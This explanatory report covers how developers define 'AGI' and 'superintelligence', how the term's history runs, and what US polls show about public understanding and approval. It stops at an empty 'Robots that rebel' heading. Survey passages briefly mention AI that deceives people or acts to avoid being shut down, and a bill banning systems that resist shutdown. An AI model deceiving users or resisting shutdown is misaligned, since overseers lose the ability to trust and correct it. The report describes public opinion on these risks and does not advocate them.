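# What people think AI developers are building, and why the goal called "AGI" has no agreed meaning

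## What do AI developers say they are building, and what does "AGI" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have at some point said that AGI is their goal. Some now prefer "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than humans in most or all domains. The companies define these words differently, and a few do not define them at all. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as an "illusion of consensus", in which the term is so familiar that people assume they share an understanding of it and so do not argue openly about what AI research is for.

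### Narrow AI, language models, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI is AI for one kind of task. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. A machine that reads postcodes on envelopes is another example.

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are built on large language models. A developer trains such a model on an enormous quantity of text, and the basic training task, predicting the next word, seems narrow. Yet the same model can translate a letter, explain a tax form and find the fault in a computer program. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, explains why in Musser's September 2026 magazine article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He says that to predict text well, a model has to pick up grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, after which the range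 of things people can ask it to do becomes open-ended.

Agüera y Arcas also distinguishes between how many kinds of task a system can handle and how well it handles them, which discussions of AGI often confuse. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for anything else. The first large language models were barely articulate, but people could ask them about anything, so he considers them AGI on the basis of breadth alone. Most definitions also require a level of skill, set by a human standard, or comparator. The comparator might be an average adult or the best expert in the field, and much of the disagreement about AGI is about which comparator to use.

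People dispute whether any existing system qualifies as AGI, but a hypothetical example is a system that an employer could put into almost any desk job. It could keep the books at one firm and handle complaints at another, and it would learn new software roughly as a new employee does. Superintelligence would be far more capable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word for machines that "greatly exceed the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", a phrase quoted in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of the term AGI. A clear example would be a single system that reasoned better than every mathematician and negotiated better than every diplomat. Bostrom sees human-level AI as a milestone on the way to superintelligence, and he expects the greatest risks to come afterwards.

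### Where the term came from

The ambition is as old as the field. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) opens with computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". No such machines appeared, and by the 1990s many researchers had turned to smaller problems they could solve, such as chess.

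The American physicist Mark Gubrud seems to have been the first to use the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in print, in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could take the place of human intelligence in industry or war. The phrase did not spread from his paper.

The term entered common use through a second, apparently independent coinage. The essay at jasmi.news credits the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, and says they coined it in 2002, when Goertzel needed a title for a book. TRT World credits Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin and gives the date as 2007. The two accounts are compatible, because Goertzel and Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence* appeared in 2007. It described AGI, "loosely speaking", as AI systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding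 and autonomous self-control, able to handle many kinds of complex problem in different settings and to learn to handle problems unknown to them when they were built. This definition doesn't compare the systems with humans or mention jobs or money. It does require self-understanding, an internal property that later definitions mostly dropped.

Researchers adopted the new name to protest the direction of the field. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that they wanted to get back to the original goal of broadly capable machines after projects like Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, heard the name as pejorative because it implied that everybody else was wasting their time on lesser aims. She points out that many of those aims, such as game-playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence. Researchers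 who pursued the original goal faced contempt too. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines in those years was considered "a nutcase", and Legg remembers that people considered him "at best eccentric".

Goertzel organised conferences, and people on futurist mailing lists began using the word. By 2011, Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were calling AGI the emerging term of art for "real" AI. Legg had by then co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought. OpenAI, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded in 2015, wrote the term into its mission.

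The meaning of "AGI" has changed over time. The machine Minsky imagined could grease a car, but Mitchell says the common definitions dropped physical tasks when it became obvious that robots would keep struggling with laundry and doorknobs. In Mitchell's account, AGI came to mean doing cognitive tasks, and then doing whatever a person could do at a computer connected to the internet. Over the same years, human performance, especially at work, replaced self-understanding as the test. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson had proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably, and the best-known company definition is close to his idea. The jasmi.news essay reports that some people think the meaning changed because AI companies now sell products and want practical goals, while others think the companies are diluting the goal to fit the models they already have.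 Both could be true, and we can't tell from the wording alone which matters more.

### The developers' stated goals side by side

OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 Charter, the statement of principles meant to guide how it pursues its mission, and worded the definition differently on its page *Our vision for the future of AGI*. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes 2025 statements by Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, avoids the term "AGI" and speaks of "powerful AI". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta speaks of "personal superintelligence", which he promised to "billions of people" at the start of an earnings call (South, 2026, *Meta's CEO Just Promised Superintelligence. He Thinks Everyone Will Have It*).

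| Developer | Wording | What the system must be able to do | Human standard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Charter) | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Most work that has economic value, with little supervision | Better than humans | OpenAI |
| OpenAI (vision page) | "generally smarter than humans" | Think better, across the board | Better than humans | OpenAI |
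| Google DeepMind | "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" | Most mental tasks, paid or unpaid | Equal to humans | Fletcher and Khan |
| Microsoft, on how others often see AGI | "match human performance at all tasks" | Everything people do | Equal to humans | Fletcher and Khan |
| Anthropic | "powerful AI"; "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" | Research and engineering | Experts | jasmi.news |
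| Meta | "personal superintelligence" | Not stated in the slogan | Not stated in the slogan | South |

OpenAI's two wordings do not cover the same systems. Suppose a model gives better advice than any consultant but loses track of its work whenever it is left alone with a project for a week. It might count as generally smarter than humans, but it would not meet the Charter's requirement of high autonomy. Conversely, many fast, cheap, unimaginative software agents might outperform people at most paid work, even if nobody wanted to call them smarter. In a 2023 proposal for grading levels of AGI, DeepMind researchers removed autonomy from the definition.

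The range of tasks a definition covers matters as much. A system without a robot body could easily meet Google DeepMind's definition. Whether it met OpenAI's would depend on how much of the economy's value comes from work at a screen, because the Charter doesn't exclude physical work such as nursing and plumbing. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, used the phrase "all tasks" for the common view. That standard would rule out any system without a body, and a single persistent weakness would be enough to disqualify any other.

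None of these phrases specifies which humans are meant. As Fletcher and Khan observe, the comparison could be with the best person at each task, someone picked at random, or an average over all humanity. A system might draft contracts better than most adults but worse than an experienced solicitor. It has then reached the human level in contract law if the comparison is with most adults, but not if it is with the solicitor, and the company can choose the comparison after seeing the result.

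Anthropic comes closest to saying what it compares AI with. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work by itself on tasks that take days or weeks, and available in millions of copies. That is a much higher standard than the average adult, and parts of it read more like superintelligence than AGI as DeepMind defines it. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" and proposes a test for it, which Fletcher and Khan describe. An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and if the employer then hires it, it has passed for that job. Under his test, transformative AI has arrived once AI passes for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Mann's proposal comes closer than the others to an operational definition, one that states what to observe to decide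 whether the term applies, although someone would still have to choose the jobs and run the trials.

The superintelligence slogans mostly describe whom the technology is for or what purpose it serves, rather than how capable it must be. Meta's word "personal" refers to who will have superintelligence, without specifying what it will be able to do. In late 2025 Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Suleyman to pursue "humanist superintelligence". According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*, he explained the phrase as advanced capabilities that "work for, in service of, people and humanity". Musk launched his company xAI in 2023 with the aim of understanding the true nature of the universe, which doesn't specify how capable its AI must be. xAI's chatbot Grok now belongs to SpaceX, in a business segment called Super Intelligence.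 That segment also rents out computing capacity, as Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips* reports.

Fletcher and Khan regard company definitions as political instruments that direct attention toward some abilities and help set the terms on which partners, regulators or investors can demand proof. The wording often closely matches the company's business. For example, Anthropic's models are strong at programming, and "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" makes programming central. But a company could just as well build what it believes matters and define its goal accordingly, and it is hard to tell from outside whether it did that or chose a definition to suit its business.

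### How the wording has changed

OpenAI has documented its own terms more fully than other AI developers have. Its Charter uses the word "AGI" twelve times and promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years, which nobody can judge without defining AGI.

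In April 2026, Altman (2026) restated the mission in *Our principles* but used "AGI" only twice and did not define it. He also used "superintelligence" and "truly general AI" without defining them. The promise to stop competing is absent. Instead, Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it goes further. Euronews (2026) called the change a "de-emphasis of AGI", and TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* also said that something had definitely shifted. However, the older Charter, including its definition of AGI, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

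That same month, Altman and Pachocki (2026) used the term again in *Built for broad benefit*, which lists three goals for the company: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy, and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They add that they do not want AI to automate everything, which they think would be unfulfilling and dangerous. This does not flatly contradict the Charter, since a system can be capable of most paid work without anyone using it for all of that work. Still, an assistant that helps its owner with whatever the owner chooses is a different goal from a highly autonomous system that outperforms workers, and OpenAI calls both "AGI".

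Altman has described AGI even more loosely in public remarks. In a 2024 interview he said that he no longer thought of it as "a moment in time" and that people would probably not agree even on the year it arrived. He has also described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields", a definition that jasmi.news singles out as particularly weak. In August 2025 he told CNBC that AGI was not a very useful term, because companies and individuals define it differently. Amodei objects to the term's tone, which he finds too "religious" and too much like science fiction.

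OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, continued to use the term "AGI". In September 2026, at a press briefing for the model GPT-6 Astra, he granted that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed the briefing by welcoming everyone to the AGI era. The columnist Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, interpreted Brockman's answer to the question about achieving AGI as an admission that the term had become a marketing term. Whether or not that is right, the answer gave outsiders no claim they could check.

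By then the term "superintelligence" was becoming more common. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their communications and policy documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. That definition includes narrow systems as well as general ones, so federal agencies can call a system a "super intelligence" even if it is no better than a person at any task.

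On their earnings calls for the third quarter of 2026, Zuckerberg and Musk said "super intelligence" where they used to say "AI", while the chief executives of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, still said "AI", according to a CNBC report summarised in Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026) reports that Microsoft and IBM made the switch in their written earnings releases. A company can use different terms in a release and on a call, but this second account rests on a single social-media post and deserves little weight. Meta, at least, has been consistent. Its current models are called Muse, and in October Zuckerberg described Muse as "how we bring personal superintelligence to everyone", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*.

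Within two months, Altman has used "superintelligence" both for present-day AI systems and for something that has yet to arrive. In early October he said that the word describes present-day systems' abilities more accurately than "artificial intelligence" does, but that he would not rename his company OpenSI because brands are hard to change and the public will go on saying "AI". A Russian news report, *Альтман отказался переименовывать OpenAI в OpenSI* (2026), relays these remarks, along with Musk's plan to rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which opens by arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In it they "look ahead to superintelligence".

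## What does the public think AI companies are trying to build?

Pollsters regularly ask people whether they have heard of AI and whether they like it, but seldom ask whether they know what the companies are trying to build. We can't infer this from answers to the usual questions, because someone can use ChatGPT every day without knowing that OpenAI is aiming for AGI, or tell a pollster that they oppose superintelligence just after learning what it is.

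### What people think of when they hear "AI"

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults to say in their own words what technology comes to mind when they first think of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including the films *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Images and videos were named by 7%, generative AI or large language models by 6%, the internet or technology in general by 4%, and search engines by 3%. Another 4% gave a negative opinion of AI instead of naming a technology.

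Most of these answers are products that people can already use. The wording encourages such answers because respondents had to name a technology, and their first association doesn't show what they believe companies want. The low figure for science fiction also doesn't prove that films have little influence. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an article on an October 2026 poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. His main worry is jobs, including his own, and he imagines self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He also mentions *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and says people relate to it. A self-driving truck is narrow AI and the killer robots come from a film, so neither example matches what a developer means by AGI.

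In the Pew survey, 96% had heard or read at least a little about AI, and 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. (Pew dropped a short preamble from the question in 2026, so the latest figures aren't perfectly comparable.) The share who had heard of chatbots such as ChatGPT rose from 72% in August 2024 to 87%. Awareness may now be levelling off. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 US adults each, most of whom took part in both. In February and March, 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 76% in June and July, a change too small to mean anything.

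People know much less about how AI works and what it can do. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports the American results of a 2024 survey of adults in the United States and Britain by the polling company Public First. Only 32% of the Americans surveyed were confident they could explain how modern AI models worked. Many thought AI had the traditional strengths of a computer, such as mathematics and a perfect memory, but was weak at common sense and at sounding sympathetic. Dupont and colleagues considered this almost the reverse of the truth about the language models of the time.

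A later survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), asked 2,000 US adults which things on a list AI can already do. About a quarter got at least 12 answers right, which put them in the top group, and 61% got between 8 and 11. Just under half knew that AI can deceive people, and fewer thought it could act to avoid being shut down. The scores depend on the pollster's view of what AI can do, and experts would dispute some of the answers. Still, they suggest that people are more familiar with AI's ability to recommend films and translate than with the possibility that it might act against its users' wishes.

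### Do people know what the companies are aiming for?

The most direct evidence, the Public First poll, is now two and a half years old. In it, 44% of Americans said they weren't aware that many leading AI labs were trying to create a superintelligence. The true figure may have been higher, because the pollster presented this as common knowledge in the statement itself, so people who hadn't known it had to admit their ignorance. We also can't count all of the other 56% as informed, because that group would include people who were unsure or gave no answer.

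We found no 2025 or 2026 poll that repeats this question. Awareness has probably risen since, because Zuckerberg has promised superintelligence to billions of people and President Trump has ordered federal agencies to use the phrase. But it is hard to say by how much, and the new usage could also leave people more confused. Someone who reads in a government document that "super intelligence" is the new name for AI may reasonably conclude that companies have already built it.

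The nearest recent figure concerns the companies' warnings. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September 2026 found that 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and stricter oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But respondents could have followed this news without knowing what the companies are trying to build. They could have thought, for example, that the concern was job losses or hacking.

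Many people know the products but not the companies behind them. In March 2026, researchers at the California Institute of Technology asked 2,187 registered voters which technology companies on a list they had heard of. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports that 96% had heard of Google, 74% of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI. Few respondents were bluffing, since just 1.8% claimed to know Moros, a company the researchers had made up. Education made a large difference for the newer firms. Voters with a postgraduate degree were 26 percentage points more likely to have heard of Anthropic than those with no education beyond high school.

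Three months later, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about AI tools instead. Of these, 90% were familiar with ChatGPT, 51% with Claude and 51% with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok's share was more than three times the share of voters who had recognised xAI. The samples differ, and Verasight's list put Elon Musk's name beside Grok, which must have helped some people recognise it. Even so, a gap that large suggests that many people know the chatbot without knowing the company, and people who have never heard of a company are unlikely to know its mission.

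Recognising a name on a list is easy, so it is useful to see how people answer in their own words. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) describes a poll in which 1,087 US adults spoke their answers into a microphone between 23 March and 3 April. One question listed six companies, with products for most of them, and asked whether people had strong feelings about any. Most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. Those with opinions talked about ethical conduct, privacy and surveillance, and whether the companies put profit ahead of the public good. A second write-up of the poll, also titled *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, quotes a man from Colorado who doubts that any company asks itself whether it should build something: "Just because they can with AI doesn't mean they should". Another respondent thought many of the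 companies were trying to do good things but said that "obviously profit is their bottom line".

These views about motives are sensible, but they don't show what people think the companies are making, which Slingshot never asked. Respondents might have mentioned AGI if it had, so the fact that they didn't isn't good evidence that they hadn't heard of it. A few said, unprompted, that the people building AI don't seem to feel in control of it.

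Other open-ended surveys have the same gap. YouGov asked more than 1,100 US adults what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, and found them torn over what they might be giving up in exchange for productivity. The respondents had chosen to chat with an automated interviewer and do not represent the country. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes comments that voters added to a survey. Dozens were hostile to AI and very few were positive, though the researchers didn't formally count them. One father wrote that ChatGPT had turned his teenage daughter against her family. When they could choose the subject, these people talked about what AI was already doing to them. To learn what they think is coming, a pollster would have to ask an open-ended question such as "What do you think OpenAI is ultimately trying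 to build?"

### When pollsters don't define the terms

In 2023 the Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard the moral standing of AI, asked US adults to guess how many years it would be until someone created the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), the first "human-level AI" and the first "artificial superintelligence". The questions were part of its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The institute deliberately left the terms undefined to learn how people understood them unaided. The median answers were 2 years for AGI and 5 years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Of the respondents, 34% said that AGI already existed, 23% that human-level AI did, and 24% that superintelligence did.

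These answers are inconsistent under the usual definitions. Superintelligence is supposed to be far beyond human level, so it should take longer to build than human-level AI, and fewer people should believe it exists. The respondents made no such distinction. Some may have heard "artificial superintelligence" as a grander name for AI, in which case ChatGPT would qualify. Others may have been thinking of particular feats, such as beating every human at chess.

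It is harder to say that the 34% who thought AGI existed were wrong. Google's Agüera y Arcas, who counts even the first large language models as AGI, would have agreed with them. But the question didn't define AGI, so a respondent who had thought about it and shared his view could have given the same answer, "already exists", as one who had never seen the term and was guessing from the word "general".

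In 2024, Public First asked more concretely when an AI, "either a computer program or a robot", was likely to be "as smart as a human". This time 28% thought it had already happened, and 55% expected it by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier. The pollsters then asked about an AI at least ten times as intelligent as a human. A much smaller share thought this already existed, and about half of the public expected it by the 2040s.

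"Ten times as intelligent" has no exact meaning, but it makes clear that the second machine is well beyond the first, and respondents' answers differed accordingly. People who had only the names "human-level AI" and "artificial superintelligence" gave nearly identical answers for both. The two surveys were a year apart and used different samples, so comparing them isn't a clean test of wording. Still, the comparison suggests that the public can tell the two ideas apart when a question describes them, and that the confusion in the AIMS answers came largely from unfamiliar words.

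People disagree even about what "as smart as a human" means. Over 40% of Public First's respondents said that an AI would have to feel emotions to be as smart as a human, only slightly fewer than said it would need emotions to be conscious. No developer's definition includes emotions. These respondents are closer to Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book, which required self-understanding, than to anything OpenAI or Google DeepMind has written since. One person might therefore say "2035" and mean a machine with feelings, while another means software that can do accounts, and the pollster counts both as the same answer. When a company announces that it has reached human-level AI, the first person will either disbelieve the company or believe that it has built something that can suffer.

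Surveys that leave the terms undefined are useful because they resemble how people mostly meet these terms, in headlines and advertisements that seldom define them. The AIMS results are decent evidence that in 2023 many Americans thought something called AGI was very near or already here, but poor evidence of when they expected any particular ability to arrive. The dates were also far earlier than those AI researchers gave in surveys of the same period, but those surveys described the milestone to the researchers.

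### When pollsters define the terms

By contrast, Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025, used neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". Respondents read about "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that can pursue complex goals independently and "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks". The examples included running a scientific project from start to finish, diagnosing illness as well as a specialist, carrying out a business plan over several years and drafting binding contracts. Respondents also read about "superhuman AI", meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks".

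In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49% of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years, and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. While 75% thought expert-level AI would be developed, 67% thought superhuman AI would be, and 23% believed something would prevent superhuman AI altogether. Like Public First's respondents, they saw the more capable system as further off and less certain.

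We can't tell from these dates and the AIMS ones whether the public has changed its mind, because nobody knows what the AIMS respondents meant by "AGI" or "human-level AI". Their median of two years from 2023 puts AGI in 2025, and two years from autumn 2025 puts expert-level AI in 2027. If those terms mean the same thing, people have pushed the date back by two years. If "expert-level AI" is closer to "human-level AI", which the AIMS respondents expected around 2028, people have brought the date forward by a year. Superintelligence is the easiest term to match, and the answer was about five years in both surveys. The forecast may have slipped from 2028 to 2030, or people may just say "five years" when they mean "fairly soon".

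None of these surveys gave a definition to a randomly chosen half of the sample and withheld it from the rest, so they can't measure how a definition affects the answers.

When a poll defines its terms, readers know roughly what people were responding to. If someone says that expert-level AI should wait, we know that they had just read about machines running companies and practising medicine. But respondents also read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working to develop such systems, and that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman ones, so their answers can't show how many already knew this. The answers also don't show what the same people will picture when they hear "AGI" on the news without an explanation.

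Besides defining the term, the description of superhuman AI stated that many AI researchers believe the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Such a statement could easily push people towards earlier dates, but it doesn't seem to have persuaded respondents, since few thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. People evidently don't absorb everything a pollster tells them, so they may not have absorbed the definitions either, and some probably read the list of examples but kept thinking about ChatGPT.

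### Do people approve of the goal?

Most polls on whether people approve of superintelligence come from organisations with a view about it. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 survey, organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. It presents its results as a "clear mandate" for caution and accuses many AI companies of obstructing meaningful safeguards. The AI Policy Institute's position is visible in its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), which quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who treats the results as a reason why "we need AI legislation now". The institute's June 2026 survey, *AI Toplines*, asked likely voters about many possible rules for AI.

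Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, tested a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, which reported the result in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, is also progressive. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey that Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, ran on its own in late September 2026. If anything, the Public First report leans in favor of AI. In its foreword, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation complains that the media regularly vilify AI and hopes that public support will grow as people see its benefits.

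| Poll | Sample | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues | US adults, 2024 | Trying to create a superintelligence | 23% call it a good idea |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | AI well beyond the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | 64% say never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | "AI systems smarter than humans" | 82% say companies should first show they can control them |
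| Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | A bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support it, 25% oppose it |
| Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters, September 2026 | AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose companies building it |

The figures all suggest caution, but they measure different opinions. The bill that Data for Progress tested would ban systems that can both surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut them down. A voter could support that ban and still welcome a machine that surpasses human thinking, provided people could reliably shut it down. The 82% in the AI Policy Institute's poll agreed with a conditional position, as did many of the 64% in the Future of Life Institute's. In the latter poll, 30% of respondents said that superhuman AI should never be developed, and the rest of the 64% would allow it once it was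 proven safe. This last group objects to building superintelligence under present conditions but hasn't rejected the goal, so a company that promises to make its systems safe first could claim to agree with them.

The form of a question also affects the answer. The AI Policy Institute's 82% comes from a question that asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, without giving an opposing argument, although other questions in the survey gave both sides. People tend to agree with statements pollsters give them. This effect appeared in the 2023 AIMS survey. When asked whether they supported government regulation that slows AI development, 71% of respondents said they did, but when asked whether they opposed it, 37% said they did. The two figures add up to 108%, so the wording must have affected some of the answers.

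The answer choices can matter even more. The AI Policy Institute asked its likely voters to choose between no regulation of AI systems and a temporary ban on building any that are more powerful than today's. The ban won by 63% to 17%. When the alternative to the same ban was mandatory safety measures, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. An advocate could accurately cite the same survey to say either that most voters would ban more powerful AI or that about a fifth would.

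Advocacy groups probably haven't invented the public's unease, because polls by universities and news organisations find it too. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 47% wanted US companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it. In a Politico poll, 48% favoured pausing work on more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

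However, these questions are about the pace of AI in general. A respondent who wants AI to slow down might be worried about superintelligence, but could equally be worried about fake videos or a nearby data centre. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When they had to choose, though, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some of them may object to a company building superintelligence mainly because they distrust the company.

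People's opinions also depend on what they think the technology would be used for. In the 2025 survey, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 67% thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. The Annenberg surveys found that 57% expected AI to be good for medical research over the next ten years, but only 12% expected it to be good for jobs. Public First's respondents were fairly pessimistic about superintelligence. 47% thought it would probably seek power and 40% that it would try to destroy human civilisation, while only about 30% expected it to radically accelerate economic growth and 18% expected it to end war.

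Showing people the world that AI companies hope to create may not win them over to the goal. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, November 2026) describes a poll in which Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about the futures that people in the AI industry describe. Respondents did not find Silicon Valley's versions of utopia desirable. People can know that they don't want to live on government support in a world without jobs even if they have no idea what AGI means.

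Almost all of this evidence is American, and it may not apply elsewhere. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) cites Pew research showing that Americans are less optimistic about AI than people in the rest of the world, so approval of the companies' goals could be higher in other countries. Searches turned up no poll from outside the United States that shows whether people know what those goals are.

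## How do unstated pictures of advanced AI shape arguments?

The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) says that "AGI" makes different people think of totally different things. People rarely notice this because their own picture of AGI seems obvious to them.

Suppose a woman who uses ChatGPT to write letters hears on the radio that a company expects to build AGI within three years. The presenter doesn't define AGI, so she imagines a version of ChatGPT that makes fewer mistakes and writes better letters. It still waits for her to type something and stops when she closes the window, because she didn't think to change those features. She concludes that AGI can't be very dangerous, because a program that only answers questions can't do much by itself. Her conclusion depends on a feature of ChatGPT that she carried over without noticing, though she takes it to be a judgement about AGI.

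Psychologists call this kind of inner picture a mental model. People use mental models to predict what an AI system will do. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* that cues in a situation can bring one model to mind rather than another. Someone who had just watched a film about killer robots might have interpreted the same radio item differently.

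### A better version of today's products

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected metaphors that could underlie such pictures. They recruited 12,933 Americans online between May 2023 and August 2024, about a thousand in each of twelve months. They asked participants to complete the sentence "AI is like" with the best metaphor for how AI works, and to give a reason. They removed invalid answers, including some that ChatGPT had apparently written, which left 11,790 metaphors. They then used software to group these by meaning and merged the groups by hand into 20 types.

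The most common comparisons were to tools such as calculators and Swiss Army knives (10%), brains (10%), search engines (9%), assistants (8%) and robots (8%). Nearly a third of the answers compared AI to a tool, search engine, computer or library, all of which do nothing until a person uses them. One participant described AI as "a very smart scientific calculator with access to the internet".

Someone who thinks of AI as a calculator will probably imagine AGI as a better one. They will worry about wrong answers and criminal use, but not about controlling it, because calculators have never needed to be restrained. They will expect it to affect jobs much as the spreadsheet did, by letting each accountant get through more work.

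The metaphors people start from are changing, however. Over the study period, the share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like rose by 34%. The metaphors' warmth score rose by 41%, while their competence score fell by 8%. Participants increasingly compared AI to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine. An assistant can act on its own initiative, so someone who extends that metaphor may imagine a much more independent AGI than someone who starts from a search engine.

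People's metaphors were also related to their attitudes. Age, gender, ethnicity, date and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in participants' trust in AI. Adding the types of metaphor and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness raised this to 21%. Only 57 people called AI a thief, but they trusted it much less, while those who called it a god or a brain trusted it more. Cheng and colleagues caution that their data can't show cause and effect. Someone may distrust AI because they think of it as a thief, or call it a thief because they already distrust it. Older experiments they cite on crime provide better evidence of causation. People who read about crime as a virus infecting a city were more likely to favour rehabilitation over punishment than those who read about it as a beast. Metaphors for AI could plausibly have similar effects, though Cheng and colleagues asked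 about AI as it is and never mentioned AGI.

### Robots that rebel

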